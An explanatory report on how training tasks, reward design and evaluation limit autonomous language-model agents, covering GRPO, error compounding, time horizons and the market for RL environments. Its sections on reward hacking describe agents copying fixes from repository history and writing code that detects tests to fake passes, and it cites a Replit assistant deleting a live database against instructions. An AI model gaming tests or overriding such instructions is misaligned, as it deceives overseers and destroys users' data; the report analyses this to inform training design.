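# How training data, reward design and evaluation limit the deployment of autonomous language-model agents

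## What autonomous agents are and how they are trained

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece at a time. An autonomous agent is a language model that acts through tools, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. A tool can be a command line, a search engine, a file editor, or a computer's mouse and keyboard. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) settles on a shorter definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists the main kinds in wide use: agents that write code, gather research, operate a computer through its screen, and talk with customers.

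As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models complete some tasks that take a person about a working week. The article covers November measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. It is still unclear where people can use agents, and how reliably. That depends heavily on the supply of good training tasks, on how well the scores used in training match what people want, and on whether anyone can evaluate work on long tasks.

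### An agent at work on a bug

Suppose a website's login page lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty, an example from Anthropic. The website's source code is in a repository, a folder that also stores the history of every change. The agent's only instruction is to make the login page reject an empty password. The instruction doesn't include the name of the faulty file, which may be one of thousands.

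The agent might begin by searching the repository for the word "password". The search tool returns a list of file names, and the agent opens the most likely one. It finds that the code checks the password only if the field contains something. It edits that line and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that each check one behaviour. One test fails because the page now rejects an empty field but still accepts a request with no password field. The agent reads the error message, changes the code again and reruns the tests. They all pass, so it stops and reports that it has fixed the bug.

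A separate check after the repair, rather than the agent's report, determines whether it succeeded. The tests that failed before the repair must now pass, and the tests that passed before must still pass. Anthropic makes the same distinction with an agent that books flights. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

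*daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, describes the agent's loop in symbols. At step t, the model picks an action aₜ with a probability that depends on the instruction q and the history hₜ₋₁ of all earlier actions and their results. The environment returns a result oₜ, and the pair (aₜ, oₜ) joins the history before the next step. Because every action depends on the history, an early mistake can spoil later steps.

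The agent's environment is the repository and the tools for working on it. A task consists of an instruction to reach a goal in an environment and a grader, which is the test, program, model or person that scores an attempt. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every action and result. The pass rate is the share of attempts that the grader accepts.

The same terms apply to office work. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give the example of an environment that is a copy of Excel. The agent's task is to build a table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares that table with a reference solution. Such an environment can hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one.

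Graders differ in cost and in the mistakes they make. Code is fast and cheap, but it can reject a valid answer that its writer did not foresee. A second language model, working from written criteria, handles open-ended answers better but may score the same work differently between runs. Human experts set the standard for both but are slow and expensive.

### Why text from the web teaches little about acting

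Before a language model becomes an agent, it learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage as imitation of a fixed dataset. The model learns programming languages and many facts this way, but it gets much less practice in acting, because people mostly publish finished work rather than the steps they took to produce it.

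On GitHub, where many programmers share code, the repair of the login bug would appear as a pull request, which is a proposed change with a description and the altered lines. The pull request doesn't show the search that led to the right file, and it usually omits the first repair that failed and the error message that exposed the failure. *daVinci-Dev* treats this mismatch between the finished change and the work behind it as the central difficulty in preparing models for agent work.

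That study tried to restore the missing steps. The researchers arranged each of about ten million pull requests in the order in which a developer might have worked: the problem, the relevant files, then the edits. This produced 68.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also ran an agent in working repositories and recorded what happened, including failures, which produced another 3.1 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, their largest model solved 58.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. The training recipe beat an earlier open one that used about twice as much text. Because the comparison is between whole recipes, the order of the steps may not account for all of the gain.

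Reconstruction from pull requests also leaves out files that the developer opened and rejected, because the team counted as relevant only the files that a change had touched. Collecting more pull requests would not fix this. Only recorded attempts contain such dead ends, and the team had less than a twentieth as much of that material.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate trajectories that succeeded. *CUA-SWE* (2026), which is about agents that repair software while looking at the screen, includes a small example. A fixed procedure starts a browser, applies a repair known to be correct, runs the validation command, takes a new screenshot and finishes. A grader checks the result, and only runs that pass go into the training data.

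Each accepted run then supplies five training positions, one for each action. At each position, the model receives the instruction and everything that came before the action, and has to produce the action. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that action more likely. Earlier actions and tool results serve only as context, so the model isn't scored on predicting them.

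Such a run contains no mistakes, unlike most real attempts. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) reports that about nine in ten trajectories from two versions of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified contained at least one error message. Solved tasks took an average of around 15 steps for one version and 24 for the other. A model that has only imitated clean runs has had little practice at recovering from errors. Trajectories from human experts could provide examples of recovery, but they are expensive to collect. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *Scaling Environments for LLM Agents in the Era of Learning from Interaction* that datasets made by people cannot take a model much beyond what people already know how to do.

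In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own attempts rather than from demonstrations. It might attempt the login bug 64 times, and the attempts differ because it chooses actions partly by chance. The grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, such as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. If five attempts pass, training adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in those five more likely and the actions in the other 59 less likely. One common method does this by comparing each score with the group's average.

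The method compares the scores of different attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if all 64 attempts fail or all 64 succeed. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

In reinforcement learning for chatbots, each attempt usually consisted of a single scored answer. Zhang and colleagues explain that an agent instead takes many steps, observes only part of its environment at any time, and may receive a reward for partial progress or only on completion. When the reward is sparse, meaning that it comes only at the end of a long attempt, the simplest training schemes give every action in a failed attempt the same low score, even a useful one such as a search that found the right file.

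Developers often fine-tune on selected trajectories first and then use reinforcement learning. Successful attempts from reinforcement learning can also become examples for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can work with a single good trajectory, so it is more practical when good examples are easy to get but a reliable grader is not.

### Three constraints and a common cause

Training tasks are scarce because a usable task has to meet several conditions. The software has to run, but many public repositories have unclear installation instructions or need hardware that the builder lacks. The difficulty has to suit the model, and the task's instructions have to cover everything the grader checks. According to Anthropic, a task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench could require a script without specifying where to save it, even though the tests checked only one location. People with the right expertise have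 to catch such faults, which is partly why a single task commonly costs $200 to $2,000.

Rewards go wrong when the score differs from what people wanted. In reward hacking, an agent gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug may find a programmer's later fix in the repository's history and copy it. The tests pass, so training makes the agent more likely to look up answers. Graders can also reject good solutions. In a booking test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and was marked as failing, although Anthropic judged that its solution served the customer better than the expected one.

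Evaluation gets harder as the work gets longer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation measures the difficulty of most tasks by paying skilled professionals to do them and timing the work. Each new model attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious attempts by hand. One evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. By May it was warning that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added much longer tasks, but timing a person on a week-long task still takes a week of that person's work.

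These difficulties can all stem from the lack of a trustworthy grader. Without one, reinforcement learning has no sound reward, developers cannot tell which trajectories are fit to imitate, and testers cannot tell whether the agent succeeded. Huang and colleagues contrast mathematics and programming, where a machine can easily check an answer, with policy-making and healthcare, where a verdict takes expert judgement or a long wait. Progress has been greater where answers are easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics and notes that it is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction. Agents are therefore likely to look best on work that is easiest to test.

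Even with a good grader, some difficulties remain. A program may have excellent tests but be impossible to install, and an accurate score may be available only at the end of a very long attempt. Human judgement can partly replace an automatic grader. A panel of experts can score a few dozen attempts for a benchmark, but training may need that many scored attempts for a single task.

### Capability, reliability, deployment and adoption

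Capability is what an agent can do under stated conditions. METR expresses it as a time horizon, the task length at which an agent is estimated to succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An eight-hour horizon at 50% means the agent should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person eight hours. It does not mean the agent can do a day of anyone's job, because METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and are timed using people new to the project.

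Reliability is whether people can count on an agent's performance. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its tries has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row, and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. The higher figure matters to a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but customers who each ask once for a refund need the agent to be right every time.

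An average success rate also does not show how failures are distributed across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is more useful than a 50% chance of success on every task, provided the user can tell in advance which group a task falls into.

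In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure reliability separately from capability. If p is the agent's success rate on one task, they score its consistency on that task as (2p − 1)². The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. They also measure whether small changes in wording or a failed tool lower the agent's performance, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures cause. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The study appeared in February and doesn't cover the stronger models released since.

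Deployment means putting an agent to work on real tasks whose results people rely on. Whether to deploy an agent depends on its pass rate, how much harm a failure would do and who would notice it. Rabanser and colleagues cite a failure in use in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. People can also give agents only part of the work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents at the company carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

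Adoption is how widely organisations deploy agents, and the measured rate depends on whether one counts firms, workers or tasks. Suppose 20 programmers in a company of 1,000 people use a coding agent for half of their tasks. A survey of firms would count the company as one full adopter. A survey of workers would put its adoption rate at 2%. If everyone has a similar number of tasks, the agent is used for 1% of the company's tasks.

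## What theory predicts about long tasks and sparse rewards

Simple arithmetic suggests that agents will struggle with long tasks. Small errors add up over many steps, a single score at the end of a long attempt teaches the model little, and heavy training on an imperfect score can push an agent away from what people wanted. The arithmetic is correct, but the predictions also depend on assumptions about how agents fail, some of which are wrong.

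### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that this formula assumes that every step has the same probability of success, that steps are independent, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. The paper also solves the formula for the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its success rate falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The success rate therefore falls to 50% after 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after 693 steps at 99.9%, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points makes the feasible task ten times longer.

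The best-known pessimistic version of the compounding-error argument comes from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, in March 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors*, Hassabis said that a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest", which makes the correctness of the result random. Lazzaro (2025) repeated the figure in Fortune's *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn’t match the hype*. But ITPro's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis says AI isn’t a ‘silver bullet’*, apparently covering the same event, quotes 50 to 100 steps, after which the outcome is "potentially 50/50". The lower figures fit the arithmetic better, since a 1% error rate per step gives a 61% chance of success after 50 steps and 37% after 100. After 5,000 steps the chance is about 10⁻²², which makes failure almost certain rather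 than the result random, so the 5,000 figure may be a mishearing.

Hassabis was also talking about planning with a world model, a program that predicts what will happen next. Such a plan can extend many steps using only predictions. But an agent sees the real result of each action, so it has a chance to notice that something went wrong.

### What repair changes

If an agent errs on a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of those errors, unrepaired errors occur at a rate of e(1 − r) per step. With e at 1% and r at 90%, the rate is 0.1%, and the agent has about a 90% chance of completing 100 steps, compared with 37% if it repaired no errors. But over 5,000 steps the same agent would succeed less than 1% of the time, and it would have to repair about 98.6% of its errors to succeed half the time.

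The 90% repair rate is an illustration, and measured rates are lower. Duan, Jia and colleagues studied 1,259 trajectories of agents that operated desktop programs and websites in *When to Intervene?* (2026). Two language models marked the errors and three researchers checked them. The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%, without help. At that rate, the 37% becomes about 62%.

The repair rate varied with the model and the type of task. On desktop tasks, it was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. On web tasks, where the agent ran on GPT-5, it was 32.8%. Successful repairs took a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, corrected about 19% of its wrong steps on two tests of tool use. All of these models are weaker than the best ones of December 2026.

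The formula also wrongly assumes that every unrepaired error is fatal and every repaired one is harmless. In Duan and colleagues' study, when agents made at least one error, they completed 20.6% of tasks if they repaired none of their errors and only 60.0% if they repaired all of them. They may have failed tasks despite repairing every marked error because they ran out of steps or made other mistakes that the researchers did not mark. Repairing only some errors was no better than repairing none.

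### A half-life for agents

Steps are an awkward unit for measuring task length, because one agent may take ten actions where another takes two. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) instead used METR's measure, the time a skilled person needs for the task. In Ord's model, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing, called the hazard, in every minute of that time.

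If an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its risk of failing at each moment stays the same throughout a task, its success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/T₅₀), where T₅₀ is its 50% time horizon. The success rate halves each time the task gets longer by T₅₀, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The agent's 80% time horizon is 0.32 × T₅₀.

The model fitted METR's early data reasonably well. The best agent at the time had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

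Ord withdrew his main assumption in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". A re-analysis of METR's data had fitted success rates with the formula exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where λ sets the general level of risk and k sets how the risk changes. A k of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower k means the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for people, so people's success rate drops off more slowly on very long tasks.

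Long tasks may also just be harder, without any build-up of errors. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length like a chess player's rating, with the agent as the opponent. In the simplest version, the success rate is T₅₀/(T₅₀ + t). The model fits the data about as well as Ord's original model.

Here is what each formula predicts for an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours:

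| Formula | Success on a 16-hour task | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 25% | 2.6 hours | 7 minutes |
| Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | 35% | 1.2 hours | 25 seconds |
| Length as difficulty | 33% | 2 hours | 5 minutes |

All of them match at eight hours, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 17. Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain", and much useful work requires that much reliability.

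A success curve can look as if the hazard falls during an attempt even when the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of eight hours and half have a half-life of one hour. Average success on eight-hour tasks is then about 25%. A constant hazard overall would put success on 16-hour tasks at about 6%, but it is 12.5%, because almost all the successes come from the easier kind. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of constant-hazard tasks can produce any curve of the type METR fits, provided the curve is not too steep. The evidence that changed Ord's mind therefore does not show whether the hazard falls within a task.

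### Learning from one score at the end

Low success rates also slow down training. The common method that compares each attempt's score with its group's average is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It gives each attempt an advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the rewards of all attempts at the same task. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the attempt's actions more or less likely, and its size determines how strong the effect is. If all attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero.

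If an agent passes a task 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or 73%. With 128 attempts it is 92%. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the chances fall to 6% and 12%, so most of the compute is wasted.

An agent that makes errors on 1% of its steps and repairs none of them passes a 390-step task about 2% of the time. It passes a 1,000-step task 0.004% of the time, so a developer would need about 16,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing at least one success. If the agent repaired 90% of its errors, it would pass the longer task 37% of the time, and eight attempts would nearly always include a success. The ability to repair errors can therefore determine whether a long task is useful for training.

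A single success among many failures has a large effect on training. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, the mean reward is 1/64 and the standard deviation is about 0.124, so the success has an advantage of about 7.9 and each failure has an advantage of about −0.13. If half the attempts had succeeded, the advantages would be 1 and −1. The lone success's large advantage is useful when the agent earned it, but a grading mistake would strongly reinforce the wrong behavior.

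The simplest form of GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every action in an attempt, whether or not the action helped. Working out which actions contributed to the outcome is called the credit assignment problem.

Repetition partly solves it, because useful actions turn up more often in successful attempts, but identifying them takes many attempts. Suppose reading the error message raises the pass rate from 2% to 4%, and the agent reads it in half of its 64 attempts. On average, it succeeds 1.28 times when it reads the message and 0.64 times when it doesn't, a difference too small to tell from chance. Over 100 similar tasks, the totals would be about 128 and 64, which is a clear signal.

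Information theory limits how much a model can learn from each score. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, whether the attempt took ten steps or ten thousand. It carries a full bit only when the pass rate is 50%. At a 2% pass rate, the average is about 0.14 bits because almost every result is a predictable failure, and 64 attempts together supply about nine bits. A demonstration, by contrast, gives the model a target at every action.

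This ceiling applies to the score, not the trajectory, which also contains test results and error messages. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found that many researchers respond to sparse rewards by scoring individual steps. A step grader could reward the search that found the right file even though the attempt failed, but its scores can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues warn that step scores used in training and evaluation may share assumptions about what counts as progress, in which case the evaluation could miss a fault in the training. A simpler remedy for sparse rewards is to choose tasks the model already solves some of the time.

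### When the score and the goal come apart

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An agent trained on a proxy for its real task, such as a set of tests, may improve at the task at first and then get worse at it while its score on the proxy keeps rising.

Suppose a coding agent can respond to a bug in three ways. It can make aimless changes, which never pass the tests. It can attempt a real repair, which passes half the time and fixes the bug whenever it passes. Or it can take a shortcut by writing code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers, which always passes and fixes nothing. At first, the agent makes aimless changes in 60% of its attempts, tries a real repair in 39% and takes the shortcut in 1%. Relative to aimless changes, each round of training doubles the odds of a real repair and quadruples the odds of the shortcut,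 because the shortcut passes twice as often as a repair.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that pass the tests | Attempts that fix the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.5% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 50.5% | 35.8% |
| 6 | 80.3% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 1.8% |

For the first three rounds, the score and the real success rate rise together. A developer who checked the agent's work by hand after the third round would find it much improved. By the tenth round, the score is nearly perfect, but the real success rate has fallen close to zero.

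Real training does not follow this exact rule, and the outcome depends on the shortcut scoring better than honest work. If an extra check caught 60% of the shortcuts, only 40% would pass, and training would come to favour real repairs even though the grader was still imperfect.

The check has to be stricter on harder tasks. Where honest attempts pass only 2% of the time, it must catch more than 98% of the shortcuts. Ordinary grading mistakes also matter more on harder tasks. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, about 1% of the passes are false when half of all attempts succeed, but about a third are false when only 2% succeed.

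An agent also has to stumble on a shortcut before training can reinforce it. Running more attempts per task helps with sparse rewards, but it also makes the agent more likely to find a shortcut. Learning how often real agents do this requires observing them.

### Rates that only measurement can supply

All of these calculations need inputs from elsewhere, and one of those inputs, the agent's error rate, can vary. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and had them keep a running total, one word per turn. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, yet within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect.

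Zhao found that the error rate also depends on how long the whole task is. On a chain of small calculations, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when those steps were the entire task, but in only 573 of 800 when the same 24 steps began a 48-step task. In further experiments, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and a second model showed a similar drop. These were arithmetic exercises on small open models, so the size of the effect may be quite different for agents at work. Still, an error rate measured on short tasks may underestimate the rate on long ones.

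This complicates the dispute over hazards. In principle, repeated attempts at the same task can show whether the hazard rises or falls within it. Zhao shows that this method works only if the opening of a long task is no harder than the same steps in a short task, and in these experiments the opening was harder.

Agents repair mistakes they notice at once much more often than mistakes that stay hidden, so a single repair rate obscures a large difference. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected failed attempts at long desktop tasks and restarted each agent inside its own attempt, up to 25 steps after the decisive mistake. GPT 5.5 completed the task in 21.7% of the restarts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23.7%. Because the researchers used only failed attempts, these mistakes were harder to repair than average. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots,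 and none of the six models recovered when the mistake was 25 steps back. Telling an agent where the mistake was helped much more than telling it only that there was one.

The pass rate depends on the choice of tasks and changes during training. A task that a model never solves may become useful for training after the model improves in other ways, then stop being useful once the model always solves it. Developers therefore have to measure pass rates again for each new model.

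## What the builders of training environments report

Companies that train agents buy many of their tasks under private contracts, so little is public about what tasks cost or how many are faulty. The fullest account comes from Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in early 2026, nine on calls and nine in writing. The respondents worked at start-ups that build environments, at the leading AI developers and at newer developers.

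Barber and Denain call creating environments and tasks a key bottleneck in making models more capable. Without varied, well-made tasks, a developer risks wasting much of the compute it spends on reinforcement learning. Interviewees ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a good task. The main operational difficulty was making more tasks without lowering their quality. Demand was moving towards office work and longer tasks.

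Some of the interviewees sell environments and gain when buyers think environments are scarce. However, researchers at the labs that buy them also complained about reward hacking and poor quality. The interviewees are anonymous and the article rarely says how many held a view, so readers may give a single remark too much weight. Interviews can show what people in the field find difficult, but not how much agents would improve with more tasks. Barber and Denain expected the situation to change considerably within a year.

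### What makes a task usable

A researcher at one of the newer labs said environments must at least protect against cheating, such as looking up the solution. Builders rarely close every loophole on the first try, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations". Cheating was still the top concern, even though models cheated less than they had a year earlier.

Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. A model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score, so several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%. A rate of zero may mean that the task is impossible, and one founder would trust such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer. Another interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because training on the easier ones can help the model solve the hardest. This is more likely when the tasks require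 some of the same skills, and one researcher also asked for tasks that do.

Developers use up training tasks as their models improve, and may drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The scores are still informative then, since 64 attempts would include about 19 failures. But the pass rate can rise by only 30 more percentage points, and the model can learn more from a harder task for similar compute.

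Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on data companies, reports that a supplier can rarely sell a developer the same material twice, so it has to keep producing more. Once it has covered one branch of law, for example, it has to move on to another. Buyers also expand the material they have, in one case by turning 100,000 items into 300,000 variations.

### From code to office work

Mathematics and coding environments came first because machines can check many of the answers. By early 2026, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the market for mathematics might be shrinking, and another said that skills from mathematics tasks carry over less well to other work. Coding remained a large market, but buyers wanted environments closer to a programmer's real workplace, with an issue tracker and an editor as well as a repository. One founder expected demand to "explode" that year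 for enterprise workflows, such as filing an expense report or updating a customer's record.

Office tasks can be hard to build. Huxiu describes a manager who writes only that they want to go to Shanghai next week to see someone. The agent has to work out from chats, emails and a calendar whom the manager means and when they could meet. The supplier has to build the company's email, calendar and booking systems so that when the agent sends an email, the other systems change accordingly. The software must also return to its starting state before each round of practice and keep simultaneous attempts separate.

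Grading is also hard. An agent may send an email to the wrong person or leave out an attachment, so confirming that the email went out is not enough. Experts therefore break each request into separate criteria, sometimes more than a hundred for one task.

Many suppliers deliver something simpler, such as a fixed recording of one route through the task, which may not respond properly when a model takes another. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that suppliers have an AI model write the copy of the website and barely check it. Language models were already writing environments in early 2026, often badly. Today's models write much better software, but an environment also needs sound tasks and graders.

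### What a faulty task costs

Interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and that a price of $20,000 is possible but rare. The environment can cost extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a copy of a complex product such as Slack. The Slack copy would add $1,000 to the cost of each task if it were spread over 300 tasks. A buyer that wants exclusive rights pays four to five times as much.

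The compute used to train a model on a task can cost more than the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the compute at $2,400 per task. They assumed that a developer would use each task in five training runs, with 64 attempts per run and 500,000 tokens per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, the price customers then paid for Grok 4's output, each run would cost $480 per task.

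A developer can therefore lose $2,600 on a faulty $200 task, 13 times its price. More expensive tasks may cost less overall if fewer of them are faulty. Suppose one supplier charges $200 per task and 40% of its tasks are faulty, while another charges $1,000 and 10% are faulty. The table shows the cost per sound task, including the money spent on faulty ones.

| Compute per task | Supplier charging $200 | Supplier charging $1,000 |
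|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | $4,333 | $3,778 |
| $480 | $1,133 | $1,644 |

The more careful supplier is the better choice only if compute costs more than $1,400 per task. The lower row assumes attempts of 100,000 tokens, the average seen in August 2025 by Erdil and colleagues, whose company, Mechanize, builds tasks for sale. Their $2,400 figure was a projection for a year later. They valued compute at the price customers pay because a developer could sell the capacity instead of training with it, so the cost would be lower for a developer with spare capacity.

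The loss also depends on the type of fault. If a task is impossible, all 64 attempts fail in the first run, and a watchful developer can drop it after spending $480 on compute. A task with a loophole is harder to spot because it produces a plausible mixture of passes and failures. It can stay in use for all five runs while the model learns to exploit the loophole, and the developer then has to train the model to stop exploiting it.

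Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would be spending a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. About five months later, Barber and Denain gave a range that was still mostly below that. In November 2026, Huxiu reported prices of up to about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400) each for records of complete workplace operations, which is within Barber and Denain's range. Chinese and American prices may differ, so Huxiu's figure is weak evidence against the prediction.

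### Spending in 2026

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, though such discussions may not lead to purchases. Wing VC, an investor, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expects this to grow three to five times into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $90 million would bring the total to $450 million, less than half the amount discussed. Zhan says in a 2026 conference talk, *The RL Environment Land Grab*, that the leading labs are "budgeting billions".

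Zhan is also an investor, and Wing VC has a stake in the market it describes. Dina (2026) reported in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that Wing VC helped fund Bespoke Labs, which builds training environments, alongside people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

Sales figures are firmer but cover more than environments. Mercor recruits experts to create training data and also sells environments. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, its gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most agents. Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, put Mercor's annualised gross revenue at $3 billion by the end of October.

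Estimates for China are even less certain. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes figure that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who attributed it to executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Forbes gave no separate amount for environments. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's total budget for advanced training data at one to two billion yuan, or less than $300 million. The two figures may cover different kinds of data.

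Even the largest of these sums is small compared with spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion over a longer period (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Companies with budgets like these could afford many more tasks, so money probably doesn't limit the supply.

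### In-house teams and customers' data

One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. A developer that builds its own tasks avoids the supplier's margin and keeps its training priorities secret. It also employs the experts needed for tasks in AI research. Developers still outsource much of the routine work of copying websites because it is slow, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*.

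Huxiu's article on data companies reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba bought more from outside suppliers in 2026, while Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, rarely buys. Alibaba and ByteDance also recruit professionals through their own platforms, paying 100 to 500 yuan (about $14 to $70) for a task that can take hours, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026).

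In the United States, Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had personally invested in Deeptune (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). In November, Foody announced $750 million in new funding, partly to build more environments (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, so models probably do a good deal of its work. The share of that work that goes into writing environments is not public.

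Companies with popular products can also draw on their customers' data. Cursor, which makes coding tools, can use its users' data to build training tasks, according to Barber and Denain. Other developers have to buy such data. In China, a record of one user's actions sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan. Huxiu reports that when an app founder asked a friend at the developer DeepSeek about technical trends, the friend's advice was to stop making products and sell data. Some suppliers buy the emails, chats and business records of bankrupt companies to recreate those companies' offices as training environments.

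These records show what employees did but often not why, so suppliers still need experts to supply the reasons. Foody made a similar distinction in September 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Mercor hits 500m ARR run rate in 17 months* (2025), saying that data from product use was increasingly efficient for learning basic preferences but that users could not replace an expert who spends five hours designing an evaluation of a professional skill. Foody sells expert labour and so has an interest in this conclusion. Still, a grader has to judge answers that nobody recorded, and a record of a completed booking supplies only a realistic instruction and one acceptable answer.

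### Where the shortage lies

Many training tasks are poorly made. Huxiu describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the data was done carefully and the rest was padding. Large buyers now train models with and without each supplier's data, and permanently drop suppliers whose data does not help.

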